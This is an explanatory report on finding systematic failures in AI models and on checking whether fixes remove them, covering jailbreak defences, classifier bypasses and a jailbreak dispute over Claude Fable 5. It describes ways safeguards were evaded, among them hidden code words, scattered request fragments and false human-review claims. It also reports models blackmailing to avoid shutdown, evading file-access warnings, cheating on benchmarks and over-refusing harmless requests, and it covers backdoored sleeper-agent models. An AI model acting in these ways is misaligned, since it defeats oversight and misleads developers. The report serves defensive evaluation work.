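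To get many cases from one idea, testers turn a sentence into a template. "I didn't love the food" becomes a pattern with blanks for the negation, the verb and the thing, and a program fills in every combination. Ribeiro and colleagues used such tests on commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral:

| Sentences | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain praise or criticism | 4% failed | 15% failed | 3% failed |
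| Negated criticism, such as "The food is not poor" | 19% | 54% | 29% |
| An expected bad experience, with the negation at the end | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The plain sentences serve as a rough control, showing that the programs could interpret the words but mishandled the negation. This weakness might not show up on an ordinary benchmark. BERT, a research model, was right on 91.5% of the benchmark's sentences that contained a negation, but failed 85% of the tests with the negation at the end.

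In a two-hour experiment with 18 people, those who had the list and the templates found an average of 6.2 serious bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither. People with templates created nearly 200 cases per test. Those without them wrote only five to seven, and they often had the right idea but too few variations to expose the failure.

CheckList can only find weaknesses that somebody thinks of testing.

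### Slice discovery

Slice discovery methods automatically search for groups of errors. They come mostly from image recognition, where a "slice" is a set of examples that share some characteristic. For example, programs that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays often miss the condition in patients without a chest drain, because they have learned to look for the drain, which doctors insert as treatment.

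*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that groups an image classifier's errors and describes each group in words. The method first converts each image into a list of numbers, using a model that gives a picture and a matching caption similar numbers. It then groups images that have similar numbers and that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. Finally, it picks the phrase whose numbers best match each group. In 1,235 tests where the researchers already knew which group of images the classifier handled badly, Domino found that group 36% of the time, while earlier methods found it at most 23% of the time.

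Recovering a known slice is easier to score than finding an unknown one. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) therefore collected new images to match Domino's descriptions. Depending on the captioning method, a third to three fifths of the descriptions were nonsensical or left out the object. On images for the rest, a strong classifier failed 7% to 9% of the time. Gao and colleagues call this close to the baseline, which was 11% on the standard test images.

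But the standard test counts more answers as wrong, such as when the classifier names a different object that is also in the picture. The fresh images that Gao and colleagues collected with generic descriptions like "a photo of a banana" are a better control, and only 1.3% of those failed. By that comparison, Domino's usable descriptions did predict failures, though not many.

Descriptions from people using AdaVision, Gao and colleagues' own tool, had a failure rate of 28%. The tool lets people try a description on new images and revise it. The final test left out every image the users had already seen, so their revisions didn't bias the result.

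A group that looks convincing can still suggest a false description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to look at groups of images and describe where an object detector did badly. A description counted as correct if the detector's accuracy on matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its usual accuracy for that object. Of the 136 testable descriptions, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for groups made by the Domino method, 49% for groups made by another method, and 35% for groups of errors picked at random.

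Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in their group were about as likely to be correct (60%) as all descriptions of the groups that the two methods found (61%). This makes sense because the methods deliberately select errors, so they can fill a group with missed stop signs in snow even if the detector recognises most stop signs in snow. Three people looked at each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

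### MultiMon

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) had a language model write both the descriptions and the new tests. Their system, MultiMon, looked for failures in CLIP, a model that many image generators use to convert a prompt into numbers. If CLIP gives nearly the same numbers to "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books", the generator will draw much the same picture for both, and at least one will be wrong.

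MultiMon searched large collections of sentences for pairs like this, using a second language model to check that the meanings differed. It gave GPT-4 150 pairs at a time and asked what general kinds of failure they showed, which produced 14 descriptions, such as ignoring negation or confusing quantities. GPT-4 then wrote 82 new pairs for each description. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, at least half of the new pairs also got nearly identical numbers, and for seven, at least three quarters did.

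GPT-4 needed the collected failures to identify most of CLIP's weaknesses and could not rely on its training alone. When Tong and colleagues asked it for descriptions without showing it any failures, it named only two of the 14 weaknesses, and its descriptions produced failures 29% of the time on average.

The researchers also made a control version of MultiMon that started from random pairs of captions but kept every later step the same. Two of them judged the pictures without knowing which version had produced the prompts. At least one picture was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the control pairs. This is strong evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the 14 descriptions were responsible for the difference.

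### Programs that search for failures

Newer systems also search for the failures themselves. *ProbeLLM*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), alternates between asking a model about new topics and writing variations of questions the model got wrong. It then groups the errors by how the model went wrong. A language model describes each group after comparing its failures with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. For five models, between 32% and 51% of the errors didn't fit into any group. Some of those may be isolated, while others may belong to groups for which the search hadn't yet found enough errors. The main results cover how many errors the system finds and how tidy the groups are, but Johnson and colleagues' experiment shows why a tidy group isn't enough.

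A later system tests its explanations on new tasks. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that edit code, work with spreadsheets and handle customer requests. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The models included versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

Suppose an agent adds up some figures but stops before saving the report. ProbeAgent proposes an explanation, for instance that the agent forgets to deliver a file once it has the answer. It then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest, such as a database query whose result the agent also has to save. If there are at least three siblings and the same error recurs in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes the error to the agent and not to the original task.

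Of the 119 explanations that reached this stage, 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. The other 94 divided as follows:

| Result on the sibling tasks | Explanations | Share of the 94 |
|---|---|---|
| The error never recurred | 48 | 51% |
| It recurred in fewer than two thirds of them | 26 | 28% |
| It recurred in at least two thirds | 20 | 21% |

So about half of the explanations, though plausible enough to test, failed to predict errors on the new tasks. Some of those errors may still be systemic, because an error that shows up in 30% of suitable tasks has a 34% chance of not appearing in any of three siblings. The test can also make random errors look systemic, because the agent gets three attempts at each task and one recurrence is enough for that task to count. An error that happened at random in 10% of attempts would appear in at least two of the three siblings 18% of the time. Matched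 controls would help, because the siblings all contain the suspected trigger and so can't show how often the error occurs without it.

Huang and colleagues report much better figures for their group descriptions. Two people accepted 90% of the descriptions as accurate for a given failure and correctly rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. That shows the descriptions fit failures that have already happened, which is easier than predicting new ones. Only 33 of the 565 groups are linked to an error that passed the sibling test.

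### Groups that reflect the search

The size of a group of failures often depends on where the searcher looked. ProbeLLM writes variations of questions that a model has already failed, so one early failure can grow into a large group. In one large part of ProbeAgent's data, five starting tasks accounted for about 94% of the groups. MultiMon found confusion about time only when it searched one collection of sentences, and confusion about numbers only when it searched another. A developer should therefore rank descriptions by their failure rates on new prompts, not by how many failures they were based on.

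Faulty tests can produce groups too. When Huang and colleagues checked 20 of their test environments by hand, six had a wrong expected answer or an unclear format rule. A judge's mistakes can have the same effect on a larger scale. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tests by which models pass and fail them. In 630 records of attacks on agents, the success rates reported by AI judges differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rates when the attacks were actually carried out. Groups based on such verdicts could reflect the judge's errors more than the agents' weaknesses.

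### Trying descriptions until one fits

New prompts don't protect a developer who tests enough descriptions. Suppose the staff try 40 descriptions, all of them worthless, on 100 new prompts each, and every prompt has a 4% chance of failing. The chance that at least one description gets nine or more failures is

$$1 - 0.981^{40} \approx 0.54$$

where 0.981 is the chance that a single description gets eight or fewer. A rate of 9% looks like a real effect if the staff report only the winner. They should say how many descriptions they tried and test the winner again. The 41% for burglary stories is safe from this objection, because a rate that far above 4% would practically never arise by chance, even among thousands of descriptions.

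A stricter significance threshold also helps. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) describes a system in which a language model proposes 60 differences between two collections of text. The system keeps only those that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. At the usual threshold of one in twenty, about three of 60 worthless descriptions would pass. But the system filters on the same part of the data that supplied the language model's examples, so the remaining descriptions still need a test on new data.

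*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) uses both safeguards to look for differences between a model and a modified version of it. One language model reads roughly 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two versions differ. Another uses the description to score answers to other prompts, without being told which version produced them. A statistical correction then limits the expected share of false descriptions among those accepted to 5%.

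For a model in which researchers had edited some facts, an average of only 41 of 135 descriptions passed a statistical test on one set of prompts. Ranking one answer from each version of the model by a description that passed gave the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can therefore pass the test and still be too weak to be much use to a developer.

### Descriptions too broad to guide a fix

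A broad description can pass the test because it contains a narrower weakness. Suppose the staff had written "burglary requests set in an imaginary situation" and divided their new prompts equally among stories, games and thought experiments. If stories fail 41% of the time and games and thought experiments each fail 4% of the time, the average is about 16%, four times the control rate. The description passes, but two thirds of any training based on it would use prompts that fail no more often than the controls. Reporting the rate for each kind separately would show this.

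Automatic grouping can also put unrelated failures together. If failure A resembles B, and B resembles C, a program may group all three even though A and C have little in common. When Huang and colleagues removed a rule that prevents such chains, 650 of 961 failures ended up in one group. With the rule, they got 505 groups, but 381 of those contained only one failure, which isn't enough to identify a shared weakness.

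Fixed categories can also be too broad. One category, "incomplete" work, covered 264 of the same failures. It included both agents that planned an action without carrying it out and agents that kept researching and never wrote the file. These two problems probably need different fixes.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that specific descriptions are worth the effort. They trained the strong classifier on 20 images for each of 30 descriptions people had found with AdaVision, such as lemons next to tea, which it often mistook for consommé. Its accuracy on other images that fitted the descriptions rose from 73% to 91%, compared with 83% after training on the same number of ordinary photographs of the same objects. The classifier also got no worse at recognising things it might have started to confuse with those objects, including consommé.

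## Whether fixing single prompts leaves the weakness in place

Suppose the developer skips the search for a description and simply fixes the alarm prompt. The staff block it, send it again, see a refusal and close the report. The case against working this way has four steps:

1. The model answered the alarm prompt because of a broader weakness.
2. The patch, a change aimed at that one failure, alters the model's behaviour only on prompts very close to the reported one.
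3. The staff check the patch by sending the reported prompt again.
4. So the check comes out clean while the weakness remains.

If the first three steps are true, the harm can be considerable. In the staff's tests, the model failed on 41% of burglary requests set in stories. A patch that covers one such prompt in a thousand leaves the rate just under 41%, even though the reported prompt no longer fails. Even a patch that stops 90% of the failures leaves a rate of 4.1%, and someone who tries 50 different stories then has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. But each of these steps can be false, and the second often is.

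### Failures that a patch really does fix

Some failures have a narrow cause that an engineer can remove completely. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a programme in which Anthropic paid people to attack a model guarded by classifiers. A programming mistake let the system send up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Correcting the mistake removes the failure for every prompt, so the first step of the argument doesn't apply.

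How much a patch needs to cover is often less clear. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes two problems that government testers found. In one, material could get past the classifiers with a false note saying that a person had already reviewed it, and Anthropic patched this. In the other, a universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations so that the safeguards missed them. Anthropic didn't think blocking that one exploit was enough, so it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of attacks.

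The false note might have needed the same treatment. A classifier that accepts a false claim about human review may also accept one about a safety certificate or a court order. If it does, a patch that only detects claims about human review leaves most of the weakness in place. The staff could find out by testing the classifier on a few dozen other false claims.

### Twelve defences that did well on known attacks

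Developers often test a general defence on a fixed set of known attacks, which can mislead them just as testing it on a single prompt would. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts against a particular defence. In the automated versions, a program proposes attacks, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the best to propose better ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

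| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the user's instructions | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| Four detectors | Flag suspicious text with a separate classifier | 71% for one, over 90% for the rest |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

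On known attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the defences in the first row and 2% for MetaSecAlign. Part of the difference comes from effort, since an adaptive attacker gets many tries and learns from each. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers plenty of computing power and let them see the detectors' confidence scores, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take. A defence that fails this test could still stop an attacker with less time or skill, and they make this point about detectors.

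A successful attack on a repaired system also doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the attack may exploit a different weakness. For defences that add instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with the defence and without it, which suggests that the original weakness remained. For the other defences, the success rates show that the system still has a weakness, but not whether it is the original one. A developer can find out by checking whether the new attacks fit the description of the original weakness.

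All 12 defences were designed to do more than patch a single prompt. If training on a collection of attacks stops only similar attacks, training on a single attack is unlikely to do better by itself.

### Training on near-copies of the test

A developer can also make a test useless by training on prompts that resemble it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening with tests that put a model in an invented ethical dilemma, such as one where it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly 22% of the time.

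The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and the rate of bad behaviour fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with three times as much material. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, which covered other situations. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

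Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failures to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, whereas the tests had the model act on its own through software tools. Training on blackmail scenarios therefore addressed only one result of the gap. It also did some harm, because a low score on the blackmail test was no longer good evidence about the model.

The researchers got better results with training examples in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These examples looked quite different from the test, but they brought the rate down about as far with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in an audit. So the second step of the argument held for one set of training examples and failed for another, even though the researchers made both in response to the same failure.

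Training against a failure can also make it harder to find. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models that behaved badly whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They then searched for other prompts that caused the bad behaviour and trained the models to behave well on those. The models stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still did so when the real trigger appeared, apparently because they had learned to recognise it more precisely. A model can therefore pass every test its developers think of and still have the flaw. Because the researchers planted this flaw on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

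### One example can be enough for a whole method

The best evidence against the second step comes from Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*. They took six jailbreak methods, including ciphers, many-turn persuasion and requests nested inside another task, and gave the defence one successful example of each. They then asked a language model for 1,000 variations on each example that kept its style but requested other harmful things, and trained a classifier on these variations and on harmless prompts.

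Averaged over three models, the classifier cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%. For a variant of each method that was missing from the training, such as Morse code where the training had used other codes, the success rate fell by 93.6%. A single report of a method had therefore led to protection against most attacks using it, including new variants.

Much of this came from the variations. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the six examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both kinds of test, compared with about 1.3% with the variations. The result also depends on how the developer uses the examples. Peng and colleagues had a language model use the same material to write text patterns for a filter to block. With one example per method, the filter cut the success of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but its effect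 weakened much more than the classifier's on the unseen variants.

These tests were easier to defend against than a determined attacker would be. The researchers chose the variants themselves to imitate attackers who adapt, and they acknowledge that someone who knew how the defence worked might design attacks around it. An attacker could also switch to a seventh method if ciphers stopped working. The results therefore show that, contrary to the patching argument, a fix can cover a method, but they don't show that it covers the model's other weaknesses.

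Fixes for less clearly defined behaviour can also carry over to tests they weren't developed on. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of other models. Claude could test its ideas on some benchmarks, while the researchers withheld others. The best methods also worked on the withheld benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Depending on the behaviour, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

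This looks like the opposite of what Kutasov and colleagues found with near-copies. One likely reason is that each fix usually had to work on three to five different benchmarks, which is harder to do by learning the style of one test. The withheld benchmarks also mattered because Claude sometimes tried to cheat, and a monitoring model found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

### A classifier that learned a subject

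Sharma and colleagues tried another broad fix, training classifiers from a "constitution" that listed what to block, such as making restricted chemicals, and what to allow, such as explaining school chemistry. Language models used the constitution to write training examples, which the researchers then translated, reworded and put through various jailbreaks. The classifiers could therefore learn to recognize harmful chemistry as well as particular attacks.

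To test the classifiers, the researchers set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from tricks, some entirely new, that they had not used to vary the training examples. The model refused 14% of these attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers.

That is a good result on a proper held-out test, but attackers later found two ways around this design. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, some scattered fragments of a request through a long harmless text, and others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The disguises worked because one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer without the prompt, so neither identified what the code words stood for. Sharma and colleagues had expected something like this and trained the prompt classifier to block prompts that set up a code, but the training wasn't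 enough.

Anthropic's researchers fixed the weakness by giving one classifier both the prompt and the answer. They used their existing prompt classifier, which needed no special training for this. The weakness came from what text each classifier was given, so teaching the classifiers more code words would not have fixed it.

They then improved the design in two more steps, mainly to make it cheaper, and paid people to attack each version. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

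| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier screens for a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| A check on the model's activations screens instead | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The counts are too small to rank the versions. If the last version were no harder to break per attempt than the first, testers would still find this few jailbreaks in it about 15% of the time. The three new versions together had eight jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce an improvement this large only about 4% of the time. So the redesign probably helped, although the questions and payments also changed.

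Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak for the third version that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside it did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak for the last version. The attacks that remain may also be less useful, because jailbreaks can make the model less capable. Two attacks of the kind that beat the first version cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%, though attackers may well find others that lower it less.

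### Prompts chosen to beat an older model

Developers often try to show that a new model is more robust by testing it with attacks that worked on the old one. This makes the new model look better than it is. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 prompts, and the old and new models each fail on 200 of them, with 40 in common. The two are equally vulnerable. But if the developer tests only the 200 prompts that the old model failed on, the new one refuses 80% of them and the old one refuses none. Testing only the 200 that the new model failed on would give the opposite result.

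OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts for GPT-6 Astra using programs it had instructed to attack earlier models, and it notes that it therefore expects those models to score lower. If OpenAI built its cybersecurity tests the same way, some of the gap between Astra's 91.5% refusal rate and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% comes from the choice of prompts.

Half of the fixed prompts came from a held-out attacker, an attacking program that had produced none of Astra's training data. A model trained on thousands of attacks from one program may have learned that program's patterns, so a program with different patterns provides a fairer test. But the held-out attacker also generated its prompts to beat older models, so they still favour Astra.

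OpenAI's multi-turn test avoids both problems. Its attackers converse with the model under test and adjust their approach to its replies, so each model faces attacks developed against it. With a budget of ten attempts, for example, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI describes these attackers as "quite different" from the ones used in training, and Astra still did better than earlier models. This is the best evidence in the system card that the training improved the model's behavior beyond the training examples. However, the attackers came out of OpenAI's own red-teaming, so they may share some blind spots with the people who trained the model.

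Another safeguard is for developers to write a test after training has finished, because the model can't have practised on it. OpenAI wrote such a test to check whether a model respects warnings, such as a message denying it access to a file. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the warning in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, which is a large improvement, but the behaviour is still common.

### Five kinds of fix

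The evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because the studies examine different kinds of fix.

| Fix | Suitable for | Reach | Who gets wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a string | An isolated failure, or a published attack that people are copying | The string and close copies | Almost nobody, if the string is rare |
| Retrain a classifier | Harmful content or a method that someone can describe | Often a whole method and some new variants | People with legitimate work in the same subject |
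| Train the model on attacks | A weakness to one kind of attack | Similar attacks | People whose harmless requests resemble the attacks |
| Change what safety training teaches | A gap that shows up in many situations | Sometimes situations unlike the training | Hard to predict, because any behaviour may shift |
| Limit what the system can do | A weakness nobody knows how to remove | Every attack that needs the missing ability | Everyone who needs that ability |

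Blocking a string is quick, and if the string is a gibberish suffix, the block stops almost no legitimate prompts. An ordinary phrase appears in many legitimate prompts, so blocking it stops those too. For example, a filter that stopped every prompt mentioning both a novel and a burglar alarm would block legitimate requests from many crime writers, and it would still miss the harmful request if the user set it in a film instead.

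A classifier refuses more ordinary traffic when its developer makes it stricter. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

A classifier with a very low average rate of wrong refusals can still refuse many harmless requests from a few people. Suppose it wrongly refuses 0.05% of all requests, and all of those refusals fall on the 0.5% of requests that concern chemistry. Then it wrongly refuses one chemistry request in ten. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' mistakes were more noticeable on chemistry questions. A developer should therefore measure wrong refusals among the people most likely to encounter them.

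Training on attacks can make a model overcautious. In the past-tense experiment, it stopped the attack but also led the model to refuse many harmless requests. Astra, which had extra training of this kind, shows a milder version of the problem in biology. On OpenAI's tests, the share of severely harmful biology requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% with Astra, while wrong refusals of harmless ones doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested the model together with its safeguards, found larger changes, with refusals of harmful requests rising from 66.2% to 82.9% and refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 4.7%. Across a broader range of subjects, OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, so the extra wrong refusals seem to affect biologists in particular.

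Nasr and colleagues suggest a way to make such training protect against more attacks. In image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Training helped when it kept searching for new attacks, so that the model always faced attacks made against its current state. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

Changing what safety training teaches can fix the widest range of failures, but it requires a correct diagnosis. Kutasov and colleagues had to work out that the safety training lacked situations in which the model acts through tools. One of their remedies was to add descriptions of tools to existing training conversations where the model didn't need them, and this also reduced bad behaviour in the dilemmas. They recommend the broader approach for broad failures and consider it sensible to train directly on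 a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. The side effects are harder to foresee. When Qi and colleagues taught a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, the quality of its ordinary answers fell slightly.

Limiting what the system can reveal or do works even if the model remains easy to fool. In MITRE's example of the joke-telling chatbot, the developer can remove the secret code from the system prompt without losing anything useful, because the chatbot never needed it. Usually, though, the ability being removed also has legitimate uses. In 2026, Anthropic described a method for keeping knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses in separate modules of a model, which the developer can switch off. Switching off a module prevents jailbreaks from extracting its knowledge, but also prevents chemists from using it for legitimate work.

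Developers can reduce this drawback by giving vetted users more access. OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to such users through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Security staff sometimes need to write a small exploit to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with the ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Restricting access is weaker than removing the ability, because the ability is still in the model and an attacker might steal a vetted user's account or jailbreak the ordinary version.

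### How to check a fix

A developer can test directly whether a fix has removed a weakness, provided the staff set some material aside before they start.

1. Set aside rewordings of the reported prompt, other harmful requests, at least one whole attack family, and all the work of some attackers. Make the fix without looking at any of it.
2. Run the fixed system on each of these sets and report the results separately.
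3. Have people and programs attack the fixed system, knowing how the fix works. Give them the same time on the old system for comparison.
4. Send harmless requests, especially ones that resemble the attacks, and count the refusals.
5. Keep the old failures and run them again on every new version.

Suppose the staff compare two fixes for the alarm report, one that blocks the reported prompt and one that retrains the model on burglary requests in stories.

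| Test | Before | Prompt blocked | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt fails | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| New rewordings fail | 55% | 54% | 1% |
| Other burglary requests in stories fail | 41% | 41% | 5% |
| Burglary requests in cipher fail | 35% | 35% | 34% |
| Requests an expert gets answered in a day | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Harmless requests about crime stories refused | 1% | 1% | 8% |

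The two fixes give the same result when the reported prompt is sent again, but different results in the next two rows. Retraining removed most of the weakness to stories but didn't help with the cipher, which probably exploits a different weakness. It also made the model refuse about one in twelve harmless requests from people writing about crime, so the staff may want to add some harmless requests involving burglary to the training data before they release the model.

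The held-out sets stay useful only if they aren't used to develop the fix, for the same reason that a revised description needs new prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the researchers chose how to combine two classifiers using the results on their test attacks. This made little difference there, because weighting the two equally worked nearly as well.

When a test uses held-out attackers, the number of attackers matters more than the number of prompts, just as the number of rewordings matters more than the number of answers to each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier, which is a better test than the same number from one person. The conversations were recordings, though, so the red-teamers could not react to the new classifiers.

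The third item on the list therefore needs live attackers, some of whom should be human. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues add that no such test can prove a defence is robust. It can show at most that capable people tried hard to break the defence and failed, so the developer should report how long they tried and what they knew.

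Rerunning old failures takes the least effort of any test, and its results are the easiest to overrate. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI ran its collection of past jailbreaks and found no material regressions. Systematic variations on established attacks produced no working exploits on its benchmark either. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found further jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it had to add more protection. The clean run on old failures had shown only that those particular attacks no longer worked. Still, a developer who skips the test can miss an embarrassing failure. The jailbreak that worked every time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already public, and DeepSeek could have found the problem by trying it once.

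## Deciding which reported failures matter most

Testing one report properly can take days, so a developer with many reports has to triage them, deciding which to handle first and how. The order should depend on how far each failure extends and how much harm it can do. People can disagree about both. In June 2026, one of the world's most capable models went offline for more than two weeks because of a disagreement over a single report.

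### The report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public.

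Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

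The same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal" jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this, companies could release almost no new frontier models.

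Anthropic then tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

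On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

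### How narrow the jailbreak was

The government had some reason to worry. Fable 5 has the underlying abilities of Mythos 5, and one report had shown a way past at least some of the safeguards. It didn't show how much more the same technique could do. If the worst case is a tool for attacking banks or power grids, stopping access while testers find out can be sensible, even though most such scares will turn out not to be serious.

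Myle reports in *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* that the White House demanded a model with no jailbreaks at all, and that security researchers consider this technically impossible. Britain's AI Security Institute has broken every model it has tried to break, so no current model would meet that standard.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers very little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about the technique used to get those answers. Anthropic describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Someone could make the same request about thousands of other programs, so the jailbreak may have unlocked only a few kinds of help but worked on many targets. Testing whether it exposed Mythos-level abilities would require trying it on vulnerabilities that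 weaker models can't find. Anthropic states that the jailbreak exposed no such abilities, but its published results cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

The 99% figure is similarly limited because it applies only to the technique Amazon described, not to variants. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities. So if Anthropic is right about the severity, the new classifier took very little away from attackers and causes false alarms for programmers.

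Anthropic had a strong interest in all of this, since its newest product was off the market and it was grading a failure of its own safeguards. Its first statement mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, and its 30 June account included the exploit code. Anthropic is also the source for the claim that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers in general have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

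Some outside evidence supports Anthropic on the larger point. In FAR.AI's July test of four leading models, none of the 1,500 attacks was universal on Fable 5. But those attacks were fixed in advance, and Fable 5 already had its new classifier by then. On the published evidence, the jailbreak was probably mild, but nobody outside the companies and the government can tell how broad it was.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

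Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unblock. Its classifiers for Fable 5 distinguish four kinds of request about cybersecurity, which Anthropic described in more detail after the model returned:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of a power plant | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests | Block |
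| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Block many, allow many |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the ability. The blocked requests in the third row make up most of the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests.

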